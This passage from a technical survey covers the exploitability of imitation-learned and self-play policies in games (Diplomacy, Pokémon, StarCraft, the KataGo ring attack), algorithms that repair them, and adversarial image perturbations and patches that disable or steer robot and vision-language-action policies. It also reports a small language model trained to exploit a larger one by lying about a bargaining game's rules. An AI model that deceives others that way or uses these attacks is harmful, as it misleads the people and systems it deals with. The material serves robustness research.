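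The humans' score fell from 39.1 per cent to 22.5 per cent against the better clone (the blueprint), then to 5.7 per cent when search was added. Search seems to have made a large difference, but the sample is small. A score of 5.7 per cent is equivalent to two outright wins in 35 games, compared with about eight against the blueprint. If the two agents were equally hard to beat, a gap that large would arise roughly one time in twelve. Against the search agent, the humans averaged 40 per cent in their five games as France and scored nothing with the other six countries.

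Only the blueprint faced both the experts and a trained exploiter, and the experts' 22.5 per cent was less than half of what the trained exploiter achieved. If the experts missed that much of the blueprint's weakness in 35 games, they may have missed much of SearchBot's too. Their failure to exploit SearchBot is good evidence that it has no weakness a strong player can find quickly, but much weaker evidence that it has no serious weakness.

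Gray and colleagues describe one possible weakness. When a player was about to win unless the others cooperated to stop it, SearchBot sometimes kept attacking its natural allies. An exploiter that took an early lead against six copies of SearchBot might benefit from this.

### Copying a robust agent

If SearchBot is as robust as the human games suggest, copying it lost much of that robustness. The recordings came from SearchBot playing itself, so they contain few of the strange positions an exploiter would create. SearchBot can search for a reply in such a position, while its clone has to generalise from more ordinary ones. General copying errors probably also contributed, since the clone was a weaker player than the original. The experiment doesn't separate these causes.

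The experiment also doesn't show how much weakness the copying added, because the team trained no exploiter against SearchBot itself. Gray and colleagues argue that SearchBot is almost certainly less exploitable than its clone, so a similar exploiter would probably score at most 42 per cent against it. This is plausible, but it assumes that SearchBot's strength at ordinary play carries over to play against an exploiter.

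The clone of SearchBot lost less to its exploiter than the clone of human play did, which suggests that a clone inherits some of its source's robustness as well as its weaknesses.

SearchBot's protection also depends partly on keeping its random seed secret. It draws its orders from the final round of its simulation, which often strongly favours one choice, but the favoured choice can change with the seed. An opponent who doesn't know the seed therefore faces the average policy across seeds, which is harder to exploit. For the first turn of the game, the final policy from a single seed had an exploitability of 0.0088, while the average over 1,024 seeds had 0.00038.

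### When the exploiter decides the ranking

Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, tried to improve a policy cloned from human play. Their method, sampled best response, draws candidate orders for one player and likely orders for the other six. It then picks the candidate that leads to the best position one turn later, according to a value network. A new policy network learns to imitate these choices, and the process repeats from that network.

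The team compared iterated best response (IBR), which always responds to the latest network, with FPPI-1 and FPPI-2, which approximate fictitious play. All three versions became much stronger than the clone they started from. One FPPI-2 agent averaged 20.8 per cent against six clones, while one clone averaged 1.1 per cent against six FPPI-2 agents.

Whether they also became harder to exploit depends on the exploiter. Both of the team's exploiters used sampled best response. The "few-shot" exploiter took its candidate orders from the human clone and its value network from an unrelated training run, so all it used from the target was a few samples of its play. The stronger exploiter also drew candidates from the target and used the target's value network. The table gives each exploiter's lower bounds on exploitability, using four samples of the opponents' orders.

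| Target | Few-shot exploiter | Strongest exploiter found |
|---|---|---|
| IBR | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| FPPI-1 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| FPPI-2 | 0.14 | 0.41 |

FPPI-1 appears by far the most exploitable when tested with the first exploiter, but FPPI-2 appears slightly more exploitable when tested with the second. The few-shot exploiter did worse against IBR and FPPI-2 than against the human clone, which suggests that practice had made those agents more robust, but with the strongest exploiters the order was no longer clear.

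The clone may look more robust than it is, and Anthony and colleagues offer a likely reason. The value network trained on human games was inaccurate for games between clones, so the exploiter they used against the clone had to use another agent's value network.

They also warn that a low score for the exploiter doesn't necessarily mean that the target plays well. Six copies of the target could follow a fixed script and unite against anyone who departs from it, which would make them hard to exploit but useless in ordinary games. This can't happen in a two-player game, where the target has no allies.

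They tested exploiters both on the final networks and on the same networks with sampled best response added during play, so their results bear on the comparison missing for SearchBot. With the strongest exploiter, adding search lowered the bound from 0.34 to 0.19 for IBR and from 0.41 to 0.27 for FPPI-2, but left it about the same for FPPI-1. Since each network had learned to imitate this kind of search, the results for IBR and FPPI-2 support the idea that a copy is easier to exploit than the search it copies. The comparison is inexact because the networks had imitated searches built on earlier networks.

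However, search made the original human clone worse. When six agents used sampled best response with the clone's policy and value network, one plain clone averaged 28.1 per cent against them, and one FPPI-2 agent averaged 73.6 per cent. The team again suspects that the inaccurate value network is the cause.

Both Diplomacy teams found that their clones were least exploitable at a temperature of 0.5. Anthony and colleagues explain this as a compromise between strong play and unpredictable play.

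### Pokémon doubles

In *VGC-Bench*, Angliss, Cui and colleagues (2025) trained exploiters against agents that play the official tournament format of Pokémon. Each player brings six creatures, chooses four for the battle and has two on the field at a time. Both players choose their moves simultaneously, and luck affects how much damage a move does.

The researchers collected more than 330,000 human games and trained a clone on the moves of players above a minimum rating. They then trained the clone further with reinforcement learning to make three stronger agents. One practised against itself, one against a pool of its past versions (fictitious play), and one against a weighted mixture of past versions that approximated an equilibrium (double oracle). The researchers repeated this with sets of 1, 3, 10 and 30 creature teams.

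For each set, Angliss and colleagues picked the highest-rated agent and trained an exploiter against it, starting from the clone's weights. After 3 million training steps, every exploiter won about 100 per cent of its games.

All four targets had started as clones and were then trained with reinforcement learning. According to the ratings, the best agent came from fictitious play for 1 and 30 teams, self-play for 3 teams and double oracle for 10 teams. The result therefore shows that this amount of reinforcement learning did not make a clone robust, but it does not directly measure how exploitable the clone was before that training.

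The ordinary matches still give a lower bound on how exploitable the pure clone is. With one creature team, the agent trained by fictitious play beat the clone in 96 of 100 games without training specifically to exploit it. The clone was also a mediocre player, losing 65 of 100 games to a program that follows hand-written rules.

The one-team result is the most striking of the four because both sides use the same team, so the exploiter can't gain from a favourable match-up. The exploited agent was also the one that did best against people. It won all five games against an intermediate player, two of five against an advanced player, and at least some games against an expert who had qualified for the Pokémon World Championships. Strong players reported that it played worse in certain situations, and they learned to beat it after enough games in a row.

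The top-rated one-team agent had already shown weakness in earlier matches between agents. It lost 83 of 100 games to an agent that was trained by fictitious play without any human data and had never trained against it. That second agent lost 62 of 100 games to a third, which lost 83 of 100 to the top-rated agent.

### StarCraft agents and a fixed set of opponents

Much larger projects have trained agents on human games without testing them against an exploiter. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark for the strategy game StarCraft II, using about 1.4 million games by players in the top 22 per cent. Its six reference agents include a plain clone, a clone trained further on games won by the best players, and agents that use offline reinforcement learning to improve on a clone.

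The benchmark evaluates each agent against seven fixed opponents: the six reference agents and a program built into the game. Its robustness score is the agent's lowest win rate against any of the seven. (The paper's formula subtracts this rate from one, which doesn't fit the reported scores.) The plain clone scored 25 per cent, and the best reference agent, which adds search during play, scored 50 per cent.

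This score measures robustness only against the opponents in the set. Each reference agent is one of the seven opponents and wins half its games against itself, so none can score above 50 per cent. The best agent's score means only that none of the other six beats it.

The team also ran AlphaStar Final, an earlier DeepMind agent that learned by playing new games with several orders of magnitude more computation. Its robustness was 100 per cent, which means that it won practically every game against all seven reference agents. Adding it to the set would reduce the robustness of each of those agents to about zero. Its wins show that they can lose nearly every game to an opponent that was not trained to exploit them. A dedicated exploiter could still show how little effort it takes to beat them, and whether a much weaker player could do it.

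Mathieu and colleagues also tried return conditioning. They labelled each recorded game as a win or a loss and conditioned the trained agent on a win, but the label seemed to have no effect, and the agent played like the plain clone. They attribute this to the randomness introduced by varied opponents and to the method's inability to combine good parts of different games.

They also point out that a win in these data is a poor sign of absolute skill, because the matchmaking system pairs players of similar strength. The winner of a game between two beginners would consistently lose to the loser of a game between two professionals.

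All of their agents therefore receive a different label, the rating of the player they are copying. At test time, the program sets this rating to its highest value. A rating summarises many games, so one opponent's blunder hardly affects it, and asking for a high rating doesn't imply a weak opponent the way asking for a high return does. But a high rating can't give the agent good replies to situations missing from the recordings.

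### Pokémon singles and anonymous opponents

*Human-level Competitive Pokémon Via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning With Transformers* tests its agents in one-on-one Pokémon battles against rule-based programs, agents cloned from human play, a strong search engine and people on a public website. The best agent reached the top 10 per cent of active players. None of these opponents had trained to beat the finished agents.

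The human players didn't know they were facing a program, and the website matched the agents with many different people. This tests ordinary strength fairly, but gives a player little chance to study one agent over a long series of games. In the tests on Pokémon doubles, strong players were able to adapt because they played such a series.

The agents sometimes made nonsensical decisions in long battles even when no opponent was trying to exploit them, particularly against rare teams or uncommon strategies. Accumulated errors could explain part of this, but poor coverage in the recordings would also be expected to cause it. An exploiter could choose a rare team and prolong the battle.

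The researchers had one agent play recent versions of itself with realistic teams, then continued training it on those games. The new agent did significantly better against itself but improved only inconsistently against people. In recordings of its battles, it seemed to treat human opponents as if they were its earlier self. The researchers then went back to the previous agent and trained it on games with deliberately unusual teams and a wider range of opponents, hoping these games would differ enough from human play that the agent's expectations about people wouldn't change.

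### Language models in a bargaining game

Language models first learn by imitating human text, and developers usually train them further with human feedback or reinforcement learning. A successful exploit therefore doesn't show which stage of training caused the weakness.

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained a small model to exploit a much larger one in a bargaining game called Trust-and-Split. In each round, two players divide ten coins, and each privately receives rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values each coin at 1. Each player sends one message, and then both request a number of coins. If they request more than ten in total, the program divides the coins in proportion to their requests.

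The game is not zero-sum. If the players are honest and give all the coins to whoever values them more, each averages 50 points a round. If both always ask for everything, each averages only 27.5. In the team's tests, players who always cooperated averaged 17.5 points against greedy opponents, who averaged 50.6.

The exploiter was Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, which has about 7 billion parameters. Its target was a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters, set to low reasoning effort. Averaged over three training runs, the small model did poorly at first, but after about 50 training steps it began to make gains against the large model, and the gap widened as training continued. A single run against GPT-5 nano, also at low reasoning effort, showed a similar pattern.

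Part of the small model's exploit was to lie about the rules. When it held scissors against rock, it sometimes claimed that scissors beats rock and that it should therefore get more coins, and the large model accepted this. The large model might have caught the lie with more reasoning, so the result may not apply to the same models at higher reasoning effort, or to the much stronger models of 2026.

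Piche and colleagues also trained exploiters against agents that had learned to cooperate but punish greed. These exploiters ended up cooperating because that earned them the most. In two of eight runs, however, the method used to train the cooperative agents led to greedy play instead.

The target in this experiment never changed, but Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) found in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* that a small language model can also steer an opponent that is still learning into play that the model can exploit.

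## Expert queries, search and adversarial training

The recordings used to train a clone rarely show how the expert would answer a move that nobody plays, and in general no algorithm can recover those answers from the recordings alone. A developer can instead ask the expert, have the agent compute a reply during the game, or train attackers and then retrain the policy on the games it lost.

### Asking about every deviation

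BLADES, an algorithm by Jingwu Tang and colleagues, extends a single-agent method called DAgger, in which the learner acts and the expert says what it would have done in the states the learner reaches. BLADES starts from an ordinary clone and repeats three steps:

1. For each player and each rule by which that player might deviate, the program plays games in which that player deviates and everyone else follows the learned policy.
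2. The expert says what it would do in the states that come up.
3. The program retrains the policy on all the answers so far, aiming for little disagreement with the expert under whichever deviation makes the disagreement largest.

If the remaining disagreement is $\epsilon$, the regret gap is at most a constant times $\epsilon u H$, where $u$ is the most the expert can lose in one step. The factor $1/\beta$ from the bound for cloning disappears because the training error now covers the states a deviating player brings about. In the ten-step game, one deviation is to enter the side line. The expert would give the refutation at each of its nine steps, and the clone's exploitability would fall from 9 to 0.

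The trouble is the number of deviation rules. Each rule picks an action for every combination of state and recommended action, so with only 20 states and two actions there are $2^{40}$ rules, about a trillion.

### Reweighting the demonstrations

MALICE, from the same paper, does without queries. It gives each demonstrated state the weight

$$\frac{d^{\hat\pi,\phi}(s)}{d^{\pi^E}(s)},$$

which compares how often the state comes up when a player deviates by rule $\phi$ from the current policy $\hat\pi$ with how often it comes up in the expert's play. The program still has to play new games to measure these frequencies, and it goes through the same enormous list of deviations. The demonstrations must also cover every state, since the weight of a missing state would be infinite.

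MALICE has the same bound as BLADES, $\epsilon u H$, without the factor of $1/\beta$ in cloning's bound, $\epsilon u H/\beta$. But $\epsilon$ is now the error after reweighting, which is harder to make small. If a state occurs three times in the data, a large weight increases the penalty for mistakes there but adds no information about how the expert plays it. Jingwu Tang and colleagues do not work out how many demonstrations or queries their algorithms need, and they leave practical versions to future work.

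### An opponent that looks for disagreement

In May 2025 Freihaut and colleagues replaced the list of deviations with a single opponent for each player, chosen anew each round. Their first algorithm, MAIL-BRO, requires a best-response oracle, a routine that returns a best response to any policy. In each round, the program gets a best response to player one's current policy, plays the two against each other, picks a state from the game and asks the expert for an action there. It then makes player one's policy more likely to choose that action in that state, and does the same for player two. The guarantee applies to the average over all rounds, so the program returns the policies from a round picked at random.

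The oracle is a lot to assume. A best response depends on the rewards, which an imitator does not see.

MURMAIL removes the oracle by training an opponent to find disagreement instead of profit. For player one, with current policy $\mu_k$, a round goes as follows:

1. The program freezes $\mu_k$, so that player two faces a problem with a single agent.
2. It gives player two an artificial reward in each state, equal to the squared distance between the expert's action probabilities and the learner's:
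$$R(s) = \sum_a \big(\mu^E(a \mid s) - \mu_k(a \mid s)\big)^2.$$
3. It trains player two by reinforcement learning to collect as much of this reward as possible. The resulting policy, $y_k$, steers games towards states where the learner least resembles the expert.
4. It plays $\mu_k$ against $y_k$, picks a state, asks the expert for an action there and updates $\mu_k$ as MAIL-BRO does.

The program then swaps the roles and repeats the steps for player two.

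The expert's probabilities $\mu^E$ are unknown, so the program estimates the artificial reward by asking the expert twice in the same state. If the answers are $A$ and $A'$, the estimate is

$$\mathbf{1}(A = A') - 2\mu_k(A \mid s) + \sum_a \mu_k(a \mid s)^2,$$

where the first term is 1 if the answers agree and 0 otherwise. Its average is exactly $R(s)$. Suppose the expert always throws rock in some state and the learner throws each shape a third of the time. The estimate is then $1 - \tfrac23 + \tfrac13 = \tfrac23$, which equals the squared distance, $\tfrac49 + \tfrac19 + \tfrac19$.

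The method works because an exploiter gains little if the learner and the expert agree in the states the exploiter brings about. The opponent $y_k$ causes about as much disagreement as any opponent could, so if that disagreement is small, even a best response gains little against the policy, whatever the true rewards are.

The drawback is the number of queries, because the training in step 3 needs the expert's answers throughout. To reach a Nash gap of $\epsilon$, MAIL-BRO needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^4$ queries and MURMAIL $1/\epsilon^8$, ignoring the size of the game. Halving the gap therefore takes 16 times as many queries with the oracle and 256 times as many without it.

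Freihaut and colleagues tested MURMAIL on the game from their first impossibility result. MURMAIL reduced the Nash gap even where cloning had failed, though cloning could be more efficient when the recordings covered both equilibrium paths.

### Exploring first and cloning afterwards

The algorithm that Freihaut and colleagues published in October 2025, MAIL-WARM, is both simpler and faster. It collects better recordings and then clones them:

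1. The program fixes player two to the expert's policy. For every state and every step of the game, it trains player one to reach that state at that step, with a reward only for arriving.
2. It keeps all the policies from these training runs. For each new game it draws one at random, plays it against the expert and records the expert's actions.
3. It clones player two from the new recordings, then swaps the roles to get player one.

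MURMAIL solves new reinforcement learning problems in every round, and greater accuracy takes more rounds. MAIL-WARM solves one problem per state and step for each side, regardless of the accuracy required. The new recordings then cover every state that an opponent can reach against the expert with more than a tiny probability. This coverage is enough because the clone's error depends on the states that come up when an attacker plays the expert.

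| Method | What it needs besides recordings | Data for a gap of $\epsilon$ | Factor for halving the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | Nothing, if the recordings cover the attacks | $1/\epsilon^2$ | 4 |
| MAIL-BRO | Expert, new games, best-response oracle | $1/\epsilon^4$ | 16 |
| MURMAIL | Expert, new games | $1/\epsilon^8$ | 256 |
| MAIL-WARM | Expert, new games | $1/\epsilon^2$ | 4 |

No method can improve on the rate of $1/\epsilon^2$, even if it can query an expert. In the grid race, a clone's Nash gap stayed constant however much data it received. MURMAIL and MAIL-WARM both reduced the gap, and MAIL-WARM needed far fewer queries.

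The full bound for MAIL-WARM is on the order of $H^7|S|^3A^3/\epsilon^2$. For 72 states, four actions, ten steps and a gap of 0.1, that is about $2 \times 10^{16}$ queries. The formula is useful for seeing how the number of queries grows, but not for planning how many to make.

Viano and colleagues extended the approach to games with too many states to visit one by one. Their exploring player earns an artificial reward for reaching unfamiliar features, and the number of queries depends on the number of features instead of states. For neural networks, they take the features from the last layer of a network that is learning to predict future exploration rewards. This version produced the Connect Four network that did better than the plain clone. Against a solver with moderate noise, at the second of five levels, it won 60 per cent of its games and the clone won 5 per cent. The solver that answered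 the queries would have won every game from the same side.

In all of these experiments the expert was a computed solution, which can be queried about any position any number of times. A person could not provide answers throughout thousands of games against opponents who deliberately steer into strange positions. A developer who already has a solver could use it to play the games directly, so the clone is mainly useful when the solver is too slow or too expensive to run during play.

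### Searching close to the clone

Search at decision time needs no expert, but it needs a simulator of the game and a way to evaluate positions. SearchBot used this kind of search to improve a policy cloned from human Diplomacy play. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) added a penalty for departing from the cloned policy.

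The penalty addresses a problem that arises with more than two players. Self-play may settle on conventions that people don't share, and an agent that relies on them does badly when it plays with people. DORA, the self-play agent that did well in two-player Diplomacy, averaged 13 per cent in 50 seven-player games with six humans each, slightly less than an equal share.

The new agent, Diplodocus, considers up to 30 likely moves for each player on every turn and computes an equilibrium among them. Each player $i$ in this calculation maximises

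$$u_i(\pi) - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i),$$

where $u_i$ is the expected result, $\tau_i$ is the clone's policy and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as they separate. If move $a$ is worth $Q(a)$ on average against the others' play, the solution is

$$\pi_i(a) \propto \tau_i(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\lambda}.$$

Suppose the clone plays one move 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent, but the second is worth 0.1 more. The agent plays the better move 23 per cent of the time with $\lambda = 0.1$, and more than 99.9 per cent of the time with $\lambda = 0.01$. With a large $\lambda$, the agent therefore plays like the clone, and with a small one it nearly ignores the clone unless the moves are about equally good.

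People differ in how carefully they play, so after the first turn Diplodocus treats $\lambda$ values of 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 as equally likely for each player. It always chooses its own moves with 0.0001, so it plays close to its best reply to opponents it models as somewhat human.

In a tournament with 62 people, two versions of Diplodocus had average scores of 27 and 26 per cent over 50 games each. An agent trained as a best response to the clone averaged 23 per cent. The standard errors are about 4 points, so the order of these three agents is uncertain. The version with the stronger penalty in training continued to predict human moves well as its play improved, whereas agents trained without a penalty came to play less like humans.

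Nobody trained an exploiter against Diplodocus, and the players did not know which of their six opponents was the program, so they could hardly study it. The penalty itself probably makes Diplodocus only slightly easier to exploit. If all players use the same $\lambda$ and have reached the equilibrium of the penalised game, the definition implies that a player gains at most $\lambda \log(1/\tau_i(a))$ by switching to a single move $a$. For a move that the clone plays once in a thousand times, this limit is 0.07 with $\lambda = 0.01$ and 0.0007 with $\lambda = 0.0001$. But the limit applies only to one turn and to moves on the candidate list. It also doesn't quite fit Diplodocus, which expects the others not to know how small its own $\lambda$ is, while an exploiter would know.

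### Playing the whole mixture

*PokaiTrainer* (Yu, 2026) did test search against an opponent that adapts. The system plays Pokémon doubles. Its networks were first trained to imitate the play in about 123,000 human games, then went through 32 rounds of self-play with search. On each turn, it lists promising moves for both sides, works out the likely results of each combination, evaluates the resulting positions with a network and solves the resulting table of values for an equilibrium. It also accounts for the creatures the opponent may be holding in reserve.

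The solution is a mixture of moves, and PokaiTrainer is harder to exploit the more closely it follows that mixture. On a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, a best response gains an average of 0.117 per decision if PokaiTrainer always plays its most likely move, 0.032 if it samples at the temperature of 0.5 that Yu used against people, and 0.0004 if it plays the full mixture.

Yu also kept the network and candidate moves the same but replaced the equilibrium calculation with decoupled UCT, a common search method in which each side picks moves from its own running statistics. The two versions were about equal when they played each other, with the replacement winning 51.7 per cent of 2,048 games. Against a simple rule-based searcher, the replacement won 85.5 per cent of games, compared with 78.5 per cent for the equilibrium version.

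They performed differently against an exploiter, a form of local best response that had access to the agent's move probabilities and the true hidden information. The table gives the exploiter's win rate over 256 games in each case, where 50 per cent means that it gained nothing.

| How the agent picks its move | Equilibrium search | Decoupled UCT |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely move | 77.7% | 74.6% |
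| Temperature 0.5 | 52.3% | 72.7% |
| Full mixture | 49.6% | 83.6% |

The first row shows that computing an equilibrium gives no protection if the agent plays only its most likely move. Decoupled UCT did worst when it played its full mixture, which spread its choices over many moves that a best response could exploit.

This exploiter was well informed, but it evaluated moves using PokaiTrainer's own tables and could not find positions that the agent's network evaluates wrongly. Such positions probably exist, since Yu reports that the network's evaluations are too optimistic early in battles. An exploiter trained on the results of whole games might find them.

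The agent won 59 per cent of 150 best-of-three sets against people on a public website. Over all its recorded runs there, it won 53 per cent of first games, 51 per cent of second games and 62 per cent of third games, so opponents did not seem to learn how to beat it within a set. They may learn over more games. The agent's most frequent challenger in private matches improved, losing 27 of the first 36 games and 21 of the next 36, but another regular opponent did slightly worse with practice.

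Most of the strength came from search. Without search, the networks' policies lost to the simple rule-based searcher. With the same search, the original clone won 70 per cent of its games against a policy that Yu trained using the *VGC-Bench* method of cloning followed by self-play. Search typically takes 2.7 seconds per decision on the standard settings.

### The attack on KataGo

Search can still fail badly when the evaluations behind it are wrong. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on KataGo, then the strongest freely available Go program. KataGo learned by self-play, searches before each move, and is far stronger than any human player.

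The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. They trained a new network from random weights in games against frozen versions of KataGo, moving on to later versions and deeper search as the new network improved. As in approximate best response, the new network's search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early and won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search. Like the exploit of AlphaZero described earlier, this depended on computer scoring rules. The team then stopped KataGo from passing early and trained a second attacker, which led KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and captured the ring because KataGo did not detect the danger in time. This attacker won over 97 per cent of games against KataGo running enough search to be superhuman, and still won 72 per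 cent when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move. Training it took less than 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo.

The attacker loses to amateur Go players, but human experts have learned to carry out its attack by hand, and the attack also works against several other Go programs. KataGo learned by self-play, so its weakness cannot come from imitating people. Policies learned by imitation are therefore not the only exploitable ones. Self-play also leaves gaps, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never see the positions an attacker would choose.

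### Three defences and new attackers

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences against the attack. KataGo's developers had already introduced the first, which was to start a small share of self-play games, initially 0.08 per cent, from hand-built positions based on the attack. For the second, the team ran nine rounds of adversarial training, in which an attacker learned to beat KataGo and KataGo then trained partly against that attacker. For the third, the team trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the convolutional networks that KataGo and similar programs use.

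The defences worked against the attacks they were built for. After training on hand-built positions, KataGo no longer lost to the original attacker. With moderate search, each version from the nine rounds won more than 95 per cent of its games against the attacker it had trained on. The team then trained new attackers.

| Defence | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
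| Hand-built positions, December 2023 network | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-built positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, final attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The attackers took far less computation to train than the programs they beat. The attacker in the first row used 6 per cent as much as its target, and the one in the fourth row less than 5 per cent. But the defences did make attacks harder. The attacker in the fourth row won only 4 per cent of games when its target examined 4,096 positions per move.

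The attacker in the first row found a new trick: KataGo gives away two stones and the rules then forbid it to recapture. All the other attackers in the table captured rings again, and the rings differed in size and shape in ways that hardly matter to a person. Human players can explain the defence to a beginner in general terms, but the networks seem to have learned it for one kind of ring at a time. Retraining adds only attacks that somebody has already found, so it has a form of the same coverage problem as imitation.

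Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defender. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest generating varied attacks with less computation, training against a population of different strategies, or updating a program while opponents are still learning to exploit it. The newest KataGo network they tested dates from May 2024, so their results do not show whether later networks are safer.

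### What each repair requires

A developer's choice depends first on what is available.

| Repair | Expert on call | New games or a simulator | Rewards or results | Extra computation during play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLADES, MURMAIL, MAIL-WARM | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| MAIL-BRO | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the oracle | No |
| MALICE | No, but every state must be in the data | Yes | No | No |
| Equilibrium search | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
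| Adversarial training | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Expert queries have the strongest guarantee, because MAIL-WARM covers every attack that matters without anyone having to anticipate it. However, the guarantee depends on the quality of the expert, and it holds for games that are small enough to explore thoroughly or have features that generalise well. Equilibrium search can find replies to unrecorded positions, but mistakes in its evaluation network carry over to those replies, and every move takes more computation. Adversarial training puts the extra work before deployment, and the developer has to keep finding attacks at least as well as future opponents will.

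These repairs can also be combined. Attackers trained against a searching agent can reveal which positions its network evaluates incorrectly, and an expert can then supply the right replies for those positions. But all of the repairs need new games or a simulator, so someone with only a fixed set of recordings is limited to the offline methods.

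## Attacks through observations, training data and other road users

An exploiter in a board game can only make legal moves, and its target sees the true position. Attackers of a robot or a self-driving car have more options. They can alter the camera images the policy receives, alter the training recordings before the policy learns from them, or drive another car in the same traffic.

Only the hostile driver resembles an opponent who plays within the rules, because that driver controls only their own movements. If an attacker adds a change $\delta$ to the observation of the true state $s$, the policy acts according to $\pi(a \mid s+\delta)$, but the consequences still follow from $s$. Equilibrium play gives no protection against this attack, because its guarantee assumes that the player knows the state. For example, a perfect Tic-Tac-Toe program can lose if an altered image hides one of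 the opponent's marks. An attacker who alters the training data changes $\pi$ itself, and can give the clone a weakness that the demonstrators never had.

### One change added to every image

A universal perturbation is a single pattern of small pixel changes that an attacker adds to every image. The attacker computes it in advance, so the attack needs no further calculation while the robot moves. Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, tested such perturbations on five kinds of cloned policy. The attacker's problem is

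$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[L(\pi(s+\delta),\,a)\big],$$

where $L$ is the loss from the policy's own training and $\epsilon$ limits the change to any one pixel. This is training in reverse. The demonstrations and the loss are the same, but the attacker keeps the policy fixed and looks for a change to the images that makes the loss large. The team allowed changes of up to 16 levels on a brightness scale of 256.

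The policies controlled a simulated robot arm in three tasks: lifting a cube (Lift), moving a can into a small bin (Can) and fitting a square nut onto a rod (Square). Plain cloning predicts the action directly. LSTM-GMM adds a memory of earlier images and predicts several possible actions with their probabilities. Implicit cloning scores many candidate actions and picks the best. A diffusion policy starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a series of actions. VQ-BeT uses a transformer to predict compressed codes for actions. The table shows success rates before and after the attack when the attacker has the policy's weights.

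| Policy | Lift | Can | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 97% → 7% | 76% → 0% | 50% → 0% |
| LSTM-GMM | 95% → 0% | 90% → 5% | 51% → 0% |
| Implicit cloning | 76% → 69% | 2% → 1% | 0% → 1% |
| Diffusion policy | 100% → 47% | 97% → 0% | 96% → 1% |
| VQ-BeT | 100% → 41% | 97% → 1% | 59% → 2% |

Implicit cloning held up best on Lift. Its results on Can and Square are uninformative, because it almost never succeeded there even without an attack. The diffusion policy and VQ-BeT also kept some of their success on Lift, though their results varied by about 35 percentage points between repetitions. Kalra and colleagues conclude that these three methods are more robust than the older two, but that conclusion is based on Lift, the easiest task, where imprecise movements can still succeed. On Can and Square, every policy that had worked before the attack failed almost completely.

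The team then tested an attacker without access to the target policy's weights, who had to compute the perturbation on one policy and use it against another. For comparison, they also added random noise within the same limit. On Lift, the perturbations hardly transferred. The largest fall was for LSTM-GMM, from 95 to 11 per cent, but random noise alone lowered it to 41 per cent.

On the harder tasks, perturbations computed on the diffusion policy did the most damage. On Can, they reduced the success rate of plain cloning to 1 per cent, LSTM-GMM to 11 and VQ-BeT to 50, compared with 72, 83 and 93 under random noise. The diffusion policy was harder to attack with perturbations computed on the other methods. On Square, it still succeeded at least 87 per cent of the time, although on Can the perturbation from plain cloning reduced its success rate to 31 per cent.

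All five policies used the same type of image network, which may be why the perturbations transferred. The team left this question open and tested no defences.

### Steering a diffusion policy

Some attacks let the attacker steer a robot rather than just make it fail. Yin, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Test-time Adversarial Takeover*, computed four image patches for each of several diffusion policies. Each patch biases the robot's movement forward, backward, left or right. A person watches the robot and steers it by switching between patches with a keyboard.

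The tasks were pushing a block in a two-dimensional simulation, flying a simulated delivery drone, and navigating rooms with a simulated robot and a real one. On each task, four researchers tried to bring the robot to a target they chose, and they succeeded in all 40 trials.

A diffusion policy refines its actions repeatedly, but the altered image guides every step, so refinement does not necessarily correct such a bias. When Yin and colleagues increased the number of refinement steps from 3 to 20 in the block-pushing task, the patches remained about as effective.

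In the simulated rooms, individual patches shifted the robot's planned movement in the intended direction for only 66 to 70 per cent of test images. The operators still succeeded because they could correct each error as they saw it. In the block-pushing task, holding one patch in place without corrections made the robot drift steadily off course.

The team also tried a more obvious method, computing what the policy would do if its goal were elsewhere and then finding a patch that produces those actions. It failed in all 40 trials on each task. In block-pushing, the team traced the failure partly to the policy, which had learned to reach a single goal and couldn't reach a displaced one even without an attack. The operators therefore got the robot to do something it had never learned to do.

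This attack requires access to both the policy's weights, to compute the patches, and the camera stream, to insert them. The patches cover a quarter of the image. Someone with that much control over a robot's camera may have simpler ways to disrupt the robot. The experiments do not show whether printed patches could steer a robot equally well.

### Printed patches and textured objects

An attacker who cannot access the camera stream may still be able to put something in front of the camera. Recent work on such attacks has focused on vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. Developers train these models largely on recorded demonstrations.

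Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, computed patches that cover about 5 per cent of the image. Using only the parts of the model that encode the image and the instruction, they optimised the patches to change the encoded image as much as possible and disrupt its match with the instruction. The table gives average success rates on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four groups of object-handling tasks.

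| Model | No patch | Random patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 75% | 53% | 0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97% | 86% | 35% |
| π0 | 85% | 81% | 54% |

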